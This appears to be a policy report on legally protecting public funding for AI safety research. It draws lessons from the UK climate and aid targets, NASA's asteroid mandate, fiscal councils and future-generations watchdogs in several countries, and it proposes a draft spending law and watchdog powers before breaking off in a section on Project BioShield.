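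A count of mentions cannot show what ministers would have done without the committee, and the study covers a decade in which the main parties agreed on the target. Climate advisory bodies have nonetheless spread to more than 40 countries, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. In Denmark, however, where governments make climate policy through agreements between parties, the advisory council was thought to have had little influence, according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*.

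The committee's annual report is a good model for reporting on research because it grades the government's plans as well as its results. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) considers Britain's international pledge to cut emissions by 68% by 2030. It sorts the cuts still needed by the quality of the plan for each:

| Quality of the plan | Share of the cuts needed |
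|---|---|
| Credible | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient | 4% |
| No plan | 17% |

This table shows, four years before the result is due, that the government will probably miss the pledge, and why. The same report also shows a weakness of setting targets early. Britain is well on its way to meeting its fourth carbon budget and has credible policies for the fifth, but governments set both under the old 80% target. The committee says that to reach net zero, Britain must now do better than those budgets require. A government can therefore obey the law and still fall behind the goal the law is supposed to serve.

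### The end of cross-party support

Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority at the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) criticised the pledge. The parties also split over the seventh carbon budget, which Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported and the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). The day before that vote, the House of Lords passed an amendment, by 61 votes to 60, regretting the budget's likely effect on energy prices and industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). An amendment of this kind registers disapproval without blocking the measure.

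In September 2026 the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, a committee of MPs, concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the political consensus behind British climate policy "has broken down". The committee blames the jump in gas prices and the rising cost of living, which it says led people to scapegoat the move to clean energy. Public opinion has shifted less than the parties' positions. The committee cites a poll in which 60% supported the net zero target and about a quarter opposed it. Three-quarters of the opponents expected the target to leave them worse off.

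Meeting the climate target means changing people's cars and boilers, while spending £200 million a year on AI safety research would cost about £7 per British household. Voters therefore have less reason to turn against a research target. However, few of them would notice if a government dropped it, and Parliament can repeal either law by an ordinary vote.

### The aid target that ministers set aside

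The International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015 required the responsible minister to ensure that Britain spent 0.7% of its national income on aid every year. If spending fell short, the minister had to explain why in a statement to Parliament, and could cite economic or fiscal circumstances. The Act made this statement the only way to hold the minister accountable, and a missed target did not make anything the government did unlawful. Aid charities therefore could not use the strategy that campaigners used in the climate cases.

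Britain reached 0.7% in 2013, two years before the law, and stayed at that level until 2020. In November 2020, with the pandemic straining the public finances, the government announced that it would spend 0.5% from the following year, a cut of about £4 billion a year. Ministers at first planned to change the law, then decided they could rely on the Act's provision for explaining why a target was missed. In July 2021 the Commons voted by 333 to 298 to return to 0.7% only once the government had stopped borrowing for day-to-day spending and debt was falling, with no deadline for either. In February 2025 a Labour government announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence.

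The law still required 0.7% throughout, but it excused a miss under the same conditions that make ministers most want to cut spending. A target with no other penalty works only while ministers want to meet it.

The law used the definition of aid maintained by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which stops British ministers from inventing their own. But that definition includes the cost of housing refugees in the donor country for their first year. These costs took up more than a quarter of British aid in 2023, so even the reduced total overstated what reached poorer countries. The annual deadline also caused problems. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that the aid department had hurried to add spending late in 2013 to reach 0.7% for the calendar year.

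### The asteroid mandate that came without money

Congress set a results target for asteroids in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. The act required NASA to find, track and catalogue near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region, with the goal of finding 90% of them within 15 years. Astronomers can measure progress without having found every object because they can estimate the total from the rate at which surveys keep finding ones they already know.

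In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not start a new programme within its budget. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in 2010 that the administration had not requested new funds for the goal and Congress had not provided any. By the end of 2020 astronomers had found roughly 40% of the objects. Congress had asked for annual progress reports for only five years, so the reporting duty ended long before the deadline. The law also set no consequence for missing the deadline.

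NASA did much better on an earlier goal, set in 1998, of finding 90% of the objects more than a kilometre across within ten years. It met that goal only a few years late. Existing telescopes could find objects of that size, but finding the smaller ones required a new space telescope. NASA gave final approval to that telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2022, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, and it is due to launch by June 2028. It should then take roughly another decade to find 90% of the smaller objects.

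The mandate had some use, because supporters of the telescope could point to an unmet legal goal when they asked for money. But Congress, which controls the agency's budget, did not fund the goal it had set.

| | Climate Change Act | Aid target | Asteroid mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Emissions limits every five years, net zero by 2050 | 0.7% of national income every year | 90% of objects over 140 metres by the end of 2020 |
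| Who reports | The minister and an independent committee | The minister | NASA, for five years |
| On a miss | The minister explains and proposes a remedy; courts can review the plans | The minister explains; courts have no role | Nothing |
| Result | Met so far; later targets at risk | Met until 2020, then dropped | About 40% found |

### Warnings that nobody has to answer

Some governments have relied on publishing forecasts without a target, hoping that bad news will embarrass them into acting. About 50 countries have fiscal councils, public bodies that independently assess the government's budget plans and forecasts. The economists Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with a council tended to produce more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and to comply better with their own fiscal rules. Debrun and Tidiane Kinda had earlier found that councils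 were associated with healthier public finances only if they had features such as legal independence and a visible role in public debate. These are correlations, and governments that already intend to be careful may be more willing to create a strong council.

Fiscal councils can also be required to accept a government's optimistic assumptions. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility must base its forecasts on stated government policy. That policy was to raise fuel duty with inflation, so the forecasts included the extra revenue, but chancellors froze or cut the duty every year from 2011 to 2024. The office repeatedly pointed this out but still had to forecast the increase. A watchdog assessing a research plan therefore needs permission to reject the plan's assumptions when it finds them unrealistic.

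The trustees of US Social Security, the federal pension system, have one of the longest records of warnings. Every year they report to Congress on whether the system can pay its promised benefits for the next 75 years. In 1994 they projected that its reserves would run out in 2029. Their 2025 report put the date for the retirement fund at 2033, after which tax receipts would cover only 77% of benefits. The report also calculated that raising payroll tax by 3.65 percentage points immediately would close the gap, while waiting until 2034 would require a rise of 4.27 points. Congress has passed no comprehensive reform since 1983, when it acted because the main fund was months from being unable to pay pensions on time.

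Congress once tried to require a response to such a warning. Under a 2003 law on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, the president must propose a bill if the trustees find in two consecutive years that general taxation will soon cover more than 45% of the programme's costs. After the first warning, President Bush sent a bill in 2008, and the House of Representatives voted to suspend the special procedure for considering it. The Obama administration sent no bill in response to later warnings. A duty to reply therefore needs an enforcer outside the legislature and the executive.

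Published forecasts of a safety research deficit would probably have even less effect than the Social Security warnings, because safety research has no equivalent of the date on which pensioners would lose money.

### Money, people or results

A target for AI safety research could specify spending, staff numbers or results. Spending is the easiest to check within a minister's time in office, although relabelling other research as safety research can inflate the figure.

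A target for the number of safety researchers would be harder to meet by relabelling other work, because an auditor can ask what each named researcher does. But training researchers takes longer than most ministers stay in post. In 2019 the British Conservatives promised 6,000 more family doctors by 2024–25, and in November 2021 the health secretary, Sajid Javid, admitted that the government was not on track. A government can raise its national figure faster by recruiting researchers from abroad, but this does not increase the number worldwide.

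The public wants results, and the asteroid mandate shows how informative a good results target can be, because nobody could have relabelled 40% as 90%. However, astronomers knew what they were counting and how to find it, while most foundational safety research lacks a comparable test. A legal duty to produce a discovery would also punish honest failure, so officials would choose discoveries they were sure of making.

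The best arrangement is probably a law that requires the government to meet a spending target and to publish how many researchers and what results it expects the money to produce. The public could then see whether spending was rising while the number of researchers was not, or whether both were rising without any progress on the listed problems.

### A draft target for AI safety research

A British version, using the one-third benchmark of £200 million a year, might read as follows.

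1. The minister must ensure that public spending on AI safety research is at least £600 million in each three-year period, and at least £150 million in each year.
2. At least a quarter of the money must go to foundational research.
3. Only the types of research listed in the schedule to this law count. Parliament may change the list only for periods that have not begun.
4. Before each period the minister must publish a plan. For each programme it must state the cost, the number of researchers, the intended results with dates, and the officials' estimate of the chance that it will deliver.
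5. The watchdog must report by 30 June each year on spending so far and on whether the plan is credible. The minister must answer each point by 15 October.
6. The minister may lower the total only for a period that has not begun, and only with Parliament's approval. The minister must add any shortfall to the next period's total.
7. Anyone with a sufficient interest may ask a court to enforce these duties.

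Clauses 6 and 7 respond to the aid cut. Under rules like these, the government could not have moved from 0.7% to 0.5% within weeks by announcing it, because a cut during a period would have been unlawful without a new Act. The draft deliberately has no exception for hard times. In a real emergency, Parliament can pass a short Act, which ministers would have to defend in a debate. They might well win, as they did in July 2021, so the clauses would make a cut slower and more public but would not prevent it.

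The duty falls on a minister because an agency cannot approve its own funding, as NASA could not for a telescope. A minister can at least press the finance ministry for money and warn colleagues that a court may rule against the government. But clause 1 does not provide any money, since Parliament still approves spending each year. If the finance ministry refused, a court could declare that the government had broken the law, but the researchers would still not have their grants. Only an arrangement that commits the money in advance would solve that problem.

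Clause 4 is meant to catch a plan like the one Shapps approved. In the court case over that plan, the government argued that its colour-coded confidence ratings were less reliable than its written descriptions of the risks, and the judge noted that the law did not prescribe how officials should present risk to a minister. The draft prescribes this, and if officials put a programme's chance of delivering at 40%, the minister could not lawfully plan as if it were certain. Officials who know that a judge may read their estimates could become vague or overcautious, so the watchdog should compare past estimates with what happened. For example, if programmes rated at 80% deliver half the time, the ratings are too generous.

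The list in clause 3 would stop a government from reaching its total by counting work such as the AI Biosecurity Lab, unless Parliament had agreed in advance to include it. However, a new kind of safety research could appear in the first year of a period and not count until the fourth. The refugee costs in the aid budget suggest that this delay is worth accepting, since a flexible definition mostly benefits the ministry that is short of money. The government can still fund the new research in the meantime, on top of the total.

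Three-year periods avoid the year-end rush that the aid department experienced, and the annual minimum stops a minister from leaving all the spending to a successor. Twelve years' notice, as in the Climate Change Act, would be far too long for AI. Three years may also be too long if the field changes quickly, but shorter periods would make it hard to fund a doctorate.

The rule on shortfalls could do harm if a government kept underspending. Suppose it spent only the annual minimum, which comes to £450 million over three years. It would miss the first total by £150 million, raising the second to £750 million. If it kept spending £450 million each period, the third total would be £900 million and the fourth £1,050 million. Researchers could not use such a sudden increase well, and a new government would have an easy excuse for cancelling both the debt and the target. Limiting the carried-over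 amount to £150 million would keep the debt small enough for a new minister to realistically repay.

The trustees' experience is the reason for combining the annual reply in clause 5 with the court in clause 7. Ministers can still give empty replies, and a court will rarely rule a reply inadequate. The watchdog could reduce this problem by publishing a list of the points ministers have left unanswered, naming the minister responsible for each.

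## Choosing a watchdog and its powers

The draft law relies on a watchdog to judge the minister's plan each June and to compare officials' past estimates with what happened. A watchdog is a public body outside the spending department that monitors and reports on it. The draft requires the minister to answer the watchdog, but gives the watchdog no way to respond if the department withholds figures, sends an empty reply or quietly drops a programme.

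Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales have created public bodies to look after the interests of people who cannot yet vote. Their powers ranged from writing reports to calling for a halt to polluting projects. The two most powerful bodies lasted only about four or five years in their original form, so anyone designing a watchdog has to ask whether their powers were the reason.

### Five powers

A watchdog can have any of five main powers:

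- Advice: it gives an opinion, which the government can ignore.
- Data: it can require public bodies to hand over figures and documents.
- Review: it can open an investigation without asking permission, publish the findings and require a reply.
- Delay: it can hold up a bill while it prepares an opinion.
- Litigation: it can ask a court to overturn a decision or to order a public body to obey the law.

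Few bodies have all five powers. The Climate Change Committee, for example, advises the government and receives a reply by a fixed date, but campaign groups brought the court cases over the government's climate plans.

Wales has several commissioners, and its deputy commissioner for future generations, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sorts them into three types. Her classification appears in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. A promoter encourages and advises public bodies. A champion defends the rights of one group of people, usually based on a declaration of rights, as the Children's Commissioner does. A regulator checks whether organisations meet legal standards and enforces them, as the Information Commissioner does for data protection. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, which the current commissioner, Derek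 Walker, calls the weakest type.

### Israel's power to delay bills

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. The commissioner could initiate bills and comment on bills and regulations in 12 policy areas, including science and technology. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) describes these powers and compares several such bodies. Only the Israeli body's founding document mentioned harm from new technologies, such as genetic engineering.

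Jones and colleagues say the commissioner had an effective veto over bills, while witnesses in Wales described a power to delay them. Both descriptions can be true, because a delay can kill a bill if the parliamentary session is about to end or the government needs the law by a certain date.

The commission had a five-year mandate. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, apparently for budgetary reasons, so the commission stopped work. There was no vote to close it, which is probably why accounts differ on the date. Members of the Knesset also complained that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

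### Hungary's power to go to court

Hungary's parliament elected its first Commissioner for Future Generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. The commissioner had to be a legal expert on the environment who had not held political office or belonged to a party in the previous four years. The job was to protect the right to a healthy environment, which the constitution guaranteed at the time.

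Citizens could complain to the commissioner, who could investigate, take cases to court and call for an end to environmentally damaging activities. The police and other enforcement bodies backed up these demands. Jones and colleagues say the office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successfully. But its remit covered only the environment, and they think it spent too much of its effort on individual complaints.

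In 2010 the Fidesz party won enough seats to rewrite Hungary's constitution. The new one, adopted in 2011, merged the country's four parliamentary commissioners into a single ombudsman's office from 1 January 2012. A deputy ombudsman now looks after future generations, with much weaker powers and a smaller budget than the former commissioner had. The deputy can propose that the chief ombudsman start proceedings, but has no independent office.

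### Finland's committee of legislators

Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament, with seats shared among the parties in proportion to their strength. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The prime minister commissions a report on the country's future every four years, and the committee prepares parliament's response. It also assesses how new technology will affect society and chooses its other subjects itself.

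The committee cannot block a bill, order an inquiry or act on a citizen's complaint, but Jones and colleagues find that governments have tended to adopt its responses and that it has some power to set parliament's agenda. They attribute its survival to support from all parties, a strong Finnish tradition of research on the future, and having legislators among its members. Because the committee is part of parliament, it has no separate office that needs protection.

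The committee's influence is hard to measure. A government might adopt a response because the committee persuaded it, or because members of the governing parties had already made sure the response would be acceptable.

### How the Welsh commissioner works

The Welsh parliament has had a duty to promote sustainable development since 1998, when the law that created it was passed, according to Carnegie UK's *Future wellbeing policy* (2026). The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 extended this idea to other public bodies. It sets seven broad goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. Each body must choose its own objectives to advance these goals, and pursue them by thinking long-term and trying to prevent problems.

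The Act also created the commissioner, whose office opened in February 2016. Sophie Howe held the post until 2023, and Walker's term runs until 2030. The Act covered 44 public bodies at first and now covers 55, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the commissioner's office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. That is about £1 for every £19,000 of spending. On that budget, the commissioner can look closely at only a few decisions.

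The strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The commissioner can examine how a public body sets its objectives and what it does to meet them, and can make recommendations. The commissioner must publish the result. A review can cover several bodies, and those under review must take part and provide evidence.

The Act tells a body to follow the recommendations, but lets it refuse if it sees a good reason or prefers a different course. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the power when they describe the recommendations as binding. Walker told the committee that public bodies have to respond to his recommendations but do not have to carry them out.

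Howe carried out both reviews completed in the office's first ten years. One covered how public bodies buy goods and services, and the other covered how the Welsh Government applies the Act (*Section 20 Review 2022*). The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that reviews take a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had changed anything. Howe replied, in effect, that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a body to act.

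One reason for the small number of reviews is that they are expensive. The office used to save for them in quieter years, but changes to accounting rules mean it can no longer keep reserves. If a review costs £300,000 and the office wants to do one every three years, it could have saved £100,000 a year under the old rules. Now it must find the whole sum in one year's budget or ask for it from ministers, who may be the people under review.

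The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called this situation "unacceptable". It asked the government to fix the accounting problem before the May 2026 election. It also wanted the Senedd to appoint and fund the next commissioner, which the Welsh Government currently does.

The commissioner also has little access to data. Public bodies do not have to send the office their objectives, plans or annual reports, and Walker has asked for a law requiring them to. They also use different formats and time periods, with some objectives covering more than a decade and others five years or less. Walker says this makes it impossible to assess their progress.

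### What persuasion has achieved in Wales

Howe's best-known intervention was against a £1.4 billion motorway to relieve the M4 around Newport. She argued that the plan was incompatible with the Act, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. Drakeford cited the cost and the damage to protected wetlands, so her opposition may have helped but probably wasn't decisive. The argument returned in October 2026, when Walker, ahead of an announcement about the M4, urged a new government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*).

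The office's own figures provide more systematic evidence. Walker made 50 recommendations in April 2025, and 50 public bodies responded. By July 2026, bodies had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026). The office says 27 public bodies support his recommendation to become accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, 38% more than when the report came out. All 13 public services boards, which are local partnerships, were working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the recommendations.

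These figures do not show what the bodies would have done anyway. Several also record promises rather than changes in services. For example, 32 public bodies have agreed to work out how much they spend on preventing problems, but the commissioner's office has so far started this work with five.

Walker's recommendation closest to research funding was that the Welsh Government reserve money for prevention and increase the amount over time. The government refused because reserved funds would leave public bodies less free to manage their own budgets, and because prevention spending is hard to separate from other spending. In the same round of replies, it endorsed 22 of the 23 recommendations aimed at public bodies in general, so ministers were evidently more willing to support advice for others than to accept limits on themselves.

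A finance ministry could make the same objections to reserving money for AI safety research. Under the Welsh Act, the commissioner can respond to such a refusal only by repeating the advice or opening a review that leads to more advice.

### Project Ynni and the new government

Walker's first formal review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), will examine how ministers and public bodies plan renewable energy and whether communities get a fair share of the benefits. He tried advice first, holding a meeting of interested groups in December 2025 and sending a minister written advice in February 2026. That advice, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026), warned that Wales needed to quadruple its renewable capacity by 2035 to meet its targets. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, which had doubted whether reviews achieve much, helped him prepare the advice.

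Walker announced the review on 15 July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). His team planned to collect views in July and August and choose the focus of the formal review in October, according to Marine Energy Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales announces review into energy policy and decision-making*. So the ban on reserves has not made reviews impossible. But the announcement came seven months after the December meeting, and the formal stage was due to start three months after that. A government can plan and pass an annual budget in less than those ten months.

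The government that received the energy advice had left office by then. Plaid Cymru, led by Rhun ap Iorwerth, took power after the May 2026 election. It had promised in its manifesto to review the Act and work with the commissioner to make sure the Act delivers "meaningful, measurable change". The Senedd committee wants draft findings by June 2027, so that any new law can take effect before the 2030 election.

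The new ministers published their plans for the four-year term in September (Nation.Cymru, *New Welsh Government sets out priorities for four-year Senedd term*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that they had begun the review. Walker had also asked them to send their own replies to his 50 recommendations by 1 November, since the existing replies came from their predecessors. When a recommendation requires only a reply, the process has to start again whenever the government changes.

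### Whether the Welsh Act needs teeth

The Senedd committee heard repeated complaints that the Act lacks enforcement power. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, said the Act had no obvious way to test whether a policy advanced the goals and no consequence if it did not. Environmental groups pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners had tried and failed to use it against planning permission for fast-food outlets. The committee also consulted nearly 350 members of the public. Most had not heard of the Act, and many felt that public bodies ignored their views.

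Many people who have worked with the Act want to keep it as it is. They include Jane Davidson, a former minister who was one of its original proponents, as well as Howe and the auditor general, Adrian Crompton. Health bodies and others argued that the threat of enforcement would damage cooperation. A council may tell the commissioner that a plan is going badly if it expects help, but it will disclose as little as possible if it expects a lawsuit. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, said the government had deliberately chosen not to give people enforceable rights under the Act.

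The disagreement narrows when people propose specific powers. Howe opposed heavy enforcement but wanted the commissioner to be able to go to court if a body failed to comply with a review's requirements. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, said courts might already be able to enforce some of the Act's procedural duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. The committee went further and asked the government to consider letting the commissioner challenge decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals.

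Howe's proposal is more practical. A judge can easily establish whether a council answered a recommendation. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a new road is contrary to seven goals, because the road might make Wales more prosperous and its wildlife less resilient. The judge would probably leave that choice to ministers, and the commissioner would have spent scarce money on a lost case.

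### Did too much power close the Israeli commission?

Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, warned the Senedd committee that the considerable powers of Israel's commissioner, including the ability to delay bills, had led the Knesset to disband the post after a single term. Jones and colleagues similarly conclude from Israel and Hungary that politicians tend to reject bodies that get too much power too early.

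The Israeli evidence is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's authority, but they also cited its cost, which may have been a real reason or a polite excuse. More importantly, the mandate lasted only five years, so opponents could let the commission end by not appointing anyone, without having to win a vote to abolish it. A weak commission on the same terms could have lapsed through indifference.

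In Hungary, the commissioner had repeatedly challenged the government and private businesses, and Jones and colleagues think this probably created pressure to weaken the office. But Fidesz merged all four commissioners, including those who didn't work on the environment, and was also weakening other checks on its power, such as the Constitutional Court. A government that wanted fewer independent critics might have removed a much weaker commissioner too, so the Hungarian case is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems.

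Finland fits the claim, since its committee has few formal powers and has lasted more than 30 years. But it also differs from the Israeli and Hungarian bodies in who sits on it. Its members are legislators from every party, so some of the people who could close the committee serve on it. Israel and Hungary barred recent politicians from serving as commissioner. That rule protected the commissioners' independence, but it may also have left them with few allies in parliament when they needed votes.

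Jones and colleagues also discuss three other bodies. Adding them gives a slightly larger sample:

| Body | Strongest power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Delaying bills | Lapsed in 2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Court cases and demands to stop harmful activity | Reduced to a deputy in 2012 |
| Finland's committee | Responding to government reports | Operating since 1993 |
| Scotland's Futures Forum | Research and events | Operating since 2005 |
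| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Research and training for officials | Operating since 2009 |
| Wales's commissioner | Published reviews | Operating since 2016 |
| Britain's Sustainable Development Commission | Advice and progress reports | Government decided to close it in 2010 |

Both strong bodies were closed or demoted, while four of the five weak ones survived. If three of the seven had been picked at random, both strong ones would have been among them one time in seven (3/7 × 2/6), so this is only weak evidence that strong powers put a watchdog at risk. The British commission was the one weak body that did not survive, which shows that having little power does not guarantee survival. The sample also leaves out regulators, many of which have lasted for decades with far stronger powers than the Israeli commissioner had. In 2017 ministers proposed abolishing the Welsh Language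 Commissioner, which enforces legal standards, but they dropped the plan in 2019.

A better explanation may be whom the powers affect. The Information Commissioner can fine companies and public agencies but cannot stop Parliament from passing a law. Israel's commissioner could obstruct the legislators who decided whether to appoint a successor. Hungary's could obstruct projects that any government wanted, and the party that took power in 2010 had enough seats to change the constitution. On this view, a watchdog can have substantial powers over departments if it does not hold up the work of the parliament that decides whether it continues. Seven cases are too few to establish this, but it fits them at least as well as the simpler claim about power.

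A watchdog also has to do more than survive. Fülöp's office handled about 100 times as many cases in one year as the Welsh office has produced reviews in ten, although a complaint is a much smaller matter than a review. If the most serious risks from AI arrive within a few years, four years of effective enforcement could be worth more than 30 years of thoughtful reports. But if a research deficit takes eight years to show, a body that closes after four or five cannot tell an inquiry what a minister knew. A watchdog should therefore publish its evidence as it goes, so that the record remains if the office closes.

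### Why powers over bills miss a research cut

Suppose a ministry plans next year's budget and leaves out a £20 million programme of foundational safety research. There is no bill to cancel the programme, which may have been part of a larger "digital research" line that has gone up overall.

The Israeli commission's power to delay laws would be almost useless here, because the only law to delay would be the one approving the whole budget. A British watchdog would have to hold up more than £1 trillion of public spending to save £20 million. No watchdog could credibly threaten this more than once. It would also provoke the legislature, and similar provocation may have led to the Israeli commission's closure.

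Hungary's power to demand an end to harmful activity would fail for a different reason, because stopping research does no immediate harm and leaves no activity for the police to shut down. Its complaints system would be more useful. Researchers are usually the first to know when a programme is closing, so letting them report it confidentially could alert the watchdog before the budget is final. But the watchdog should be free to ignore complaints, or rejected grant applicants could easily take up most of its time.

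A Welsh review could examine the cut, but only after a delay. Section 20 also focuses on the objectives a body sets for itself. If the ministry had never adopted an objective on safety research, the commissioner could recommend one, but could not say the ministry had failed to meet it. The draft law avoids this problem because its spending target and list of qualifying research exist whether or not the ministry agrees with them. A watchdog that can check spending against a target can work more like a regulator than a promoter.

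### Powers that would reach it

Five powers would make the missing £20 million visible in time and force somebody to answer for it.

1. A right to data. Each autumn the ministry must give the watchdog the planned spending on every safety research programme, next to the previous year's figure, and list any programme that it intends to close. The watchdog can also ask for the advice that officials gave the minister.
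2. A report before the budget vote. The watchdog compares the plans with the statutory target and publishes the difference while legislators can still act on it.
3. A reply from a named minister, also before the vote, that gives the reasons for the shortfall and the officials' estimate of its consequences.
4. A guaranteed vote. If the plans fall below the target, the legislature must debate the shortfall and record how each member voted.
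5. A right to ask a court to enforce the first three duties.

The right to data matters most, because the watchdog's other powers depend on it. It would also be the most likely to survive a change of government, since legislators benefit from the information and lose nothing by it. Experience in Wales is encouraging, because public bodies there agreed to measure what they spend on prevention, although they might not have accepted a reserved budget for it.

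Some of the data will be sensitive. For example, a full description of how the AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. The watchdog's staff would need security clearance, and might have to publish the cost of a programme without its details. Officials might be tempted to write less down, but the draft law requires an estimate for each programme, so omitting one would break the law.

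The effect of the guaranteed vote would depend on the country. In the United States, Congress could put the £20 million, or its dollar equivalent, back into the budget. In Britain only the government can propose higher spending, so MPs could do no more than call on it to restore the programme. The vote would still be recorded by name, so when a detection method turns out to be missing in year 8, an inquiry could see which legislators had read the watchdog's warning and voted to accept the cut.

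Of the watchdog's powers, litigation needs the tightest limits. The draft law lets anyone with a sufficient interest go to court, but this may not work as it did for the climate plans. Friends of the Earth had the money and experience to sue, and AI safety has few groups like it. University researchers are unlikely to sue the ministry that decides on their next grant. If the watchdog cannot sue either, the duties may go unenforced.

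The watchdog should therefore be able to sue, but only over missing data, reports and replies. These cases would be cheap because the facts are simple, and a minister could end most of them by handing over a document. Outside campaigners could handle disputes about whether the minister's plan is good enough. This would keep the watchdog out of the most political cases, but some weak plans would go unchallenged.

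### Staff and money

Applying the Welsh ratio of guidance to spending to the £200 million benchmark would give the watchdog less than £11,000 a year, which is far too little for AI safety research. A staff of 15, at a full cost of £100,000 each, would need £1.5 million a year, or 0.75% of the benchmark. This is close to the Welsh watchdog's entire budget, but the AI watchdog would cover one subject instead of seven goals across 55 public bodies.

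An existing commissioner could take on the work more cheaply, but might treat it as a minor part of a broad job. Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, already lists AI among his areas of interest, and his office has called for a halt to new AI data centres in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. His staff know a lot about the land and electricity that data centres use, but judging whether a cancelled project on learning theory mattered needs people who understand the theory.

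Most of those people either receive safety research grants or hope to, and a watchdog made up of them would tend to find every budget too small. One solution is to appoint researchers who agree not to apply for the money during their term or for two years afterwards, alongside auditors with no stake in the field. Recruiting from abroad would widen the choice. Finland's success is a reason to add a small parliamentary committee that receives the watchdog's reports and questions the minister. Walker has also proposed a Senedd committee for the future, according to Business News Wales' *People of Wales Must Help Shape Next Chapter of Future Generations Act* (2026). Legislators on such a committee would have a reason to defend the watchdog but no control over its findings.

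The watchdog's budget should come from the legislature, not from the ministry it monitors. The law should also let the watchdog carry unspent money into later years, because the number of investigations varies. After five quiet years, the ministry might close several programmes at once, and the watchdog would then need its savings most.

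## Protecting research money from one government to the next

A statutory target and a watchdog can expose a shortfall in AI safety research, but neither provides funding. Governments have tried to protect money for research or prevention by committing it years in advance, reserving a share of a larger budget, borrowing with voters' approval, or setting up agencies that ministers cannot easily close. Most of these arrangements are old enough to show what later politicians did when they wanted the money for something else.

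### What a yearly budget does to a four-year project

British ministers agree spending plans for several years at a time, but Parliament approves the money annually, and departments usually lose whatever they have not spent by 31 March. In the United States the financial year starts on 1 October, and Congress rarely passes all twelve of the spending bills due by then. It had completed none of them when the 2016 financial year began, according to *Public Health Service Agencies*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service. Agencies ran on a stopgap law, at the previous year's rate minus 0.2108%. They generally cannot start new programmes under such a law, so a laboratory expecting its first grant in October may wait until spring.

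Even a small budget cut can greatly reduce funding for new projects. Suppose a research agency has £100 million a year and awards only four-year grants, the same amount each year. Each year, £75 million is already promised to projects from the previous three years, which leaves £25 million for new ones. If the agency's budget is cut by 5% and it keeps its promises, the whole £5 million comes out of new grants, which fall by 20%. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, reported that its budget fell by about 5%, from £8.19 billion in 2020–21 to £7.79 billion the year after (UKRI, 2025).

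When a new government cuts research money, the cuts fall mostly on first-time applicants, because established groups hold the grants already promised. Foundational safety research is also more vulnerable to cuts than testing, because fewer of its projects can be finished within one budget year.

Longer plans help a little. In October 2025 Britain's science department (DSIT, 2025) published research budgets up to 2029–30, so funders can see more than a year ahead. But DSIT describes the figures as a guide and keeps the right to move money away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly. The plans gave the AI Security Institute a flat £60 million a year. The Treasury's announcement raised that amount within twelve months, but nothing in the plans would have prevented a cut.

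### Ten years of money for vaccines

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to develop them, because the government was the only likely customer and might no longer want them by the time they were ready.

Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, which let the health department sign a contract to buy a product up to eight years (later ten) before delivery, at a fixed price and quantity. A company could earn up to half the contract's value by reaching milestones, and received the rest only if it delivered.

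To make the promise believable, Congress provided $5.593 billion at the start to cover 2004 to 2013. This is an advance appropriation, money that a legislature commits now for spending in later years. Congress also barred the department from using more than $3.4 billion of it by 2008, according to *Project BioShield Funding*.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) reports that the department committed about $3.3 billion to vaccines and treatments for anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents, and that Congress took back or transferred the other $2.29 billion, or 41% of the total.

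That looks like a failure, but the timing and destination make it less clear:

| Destination | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled outright | $25m | 2004–2005 |
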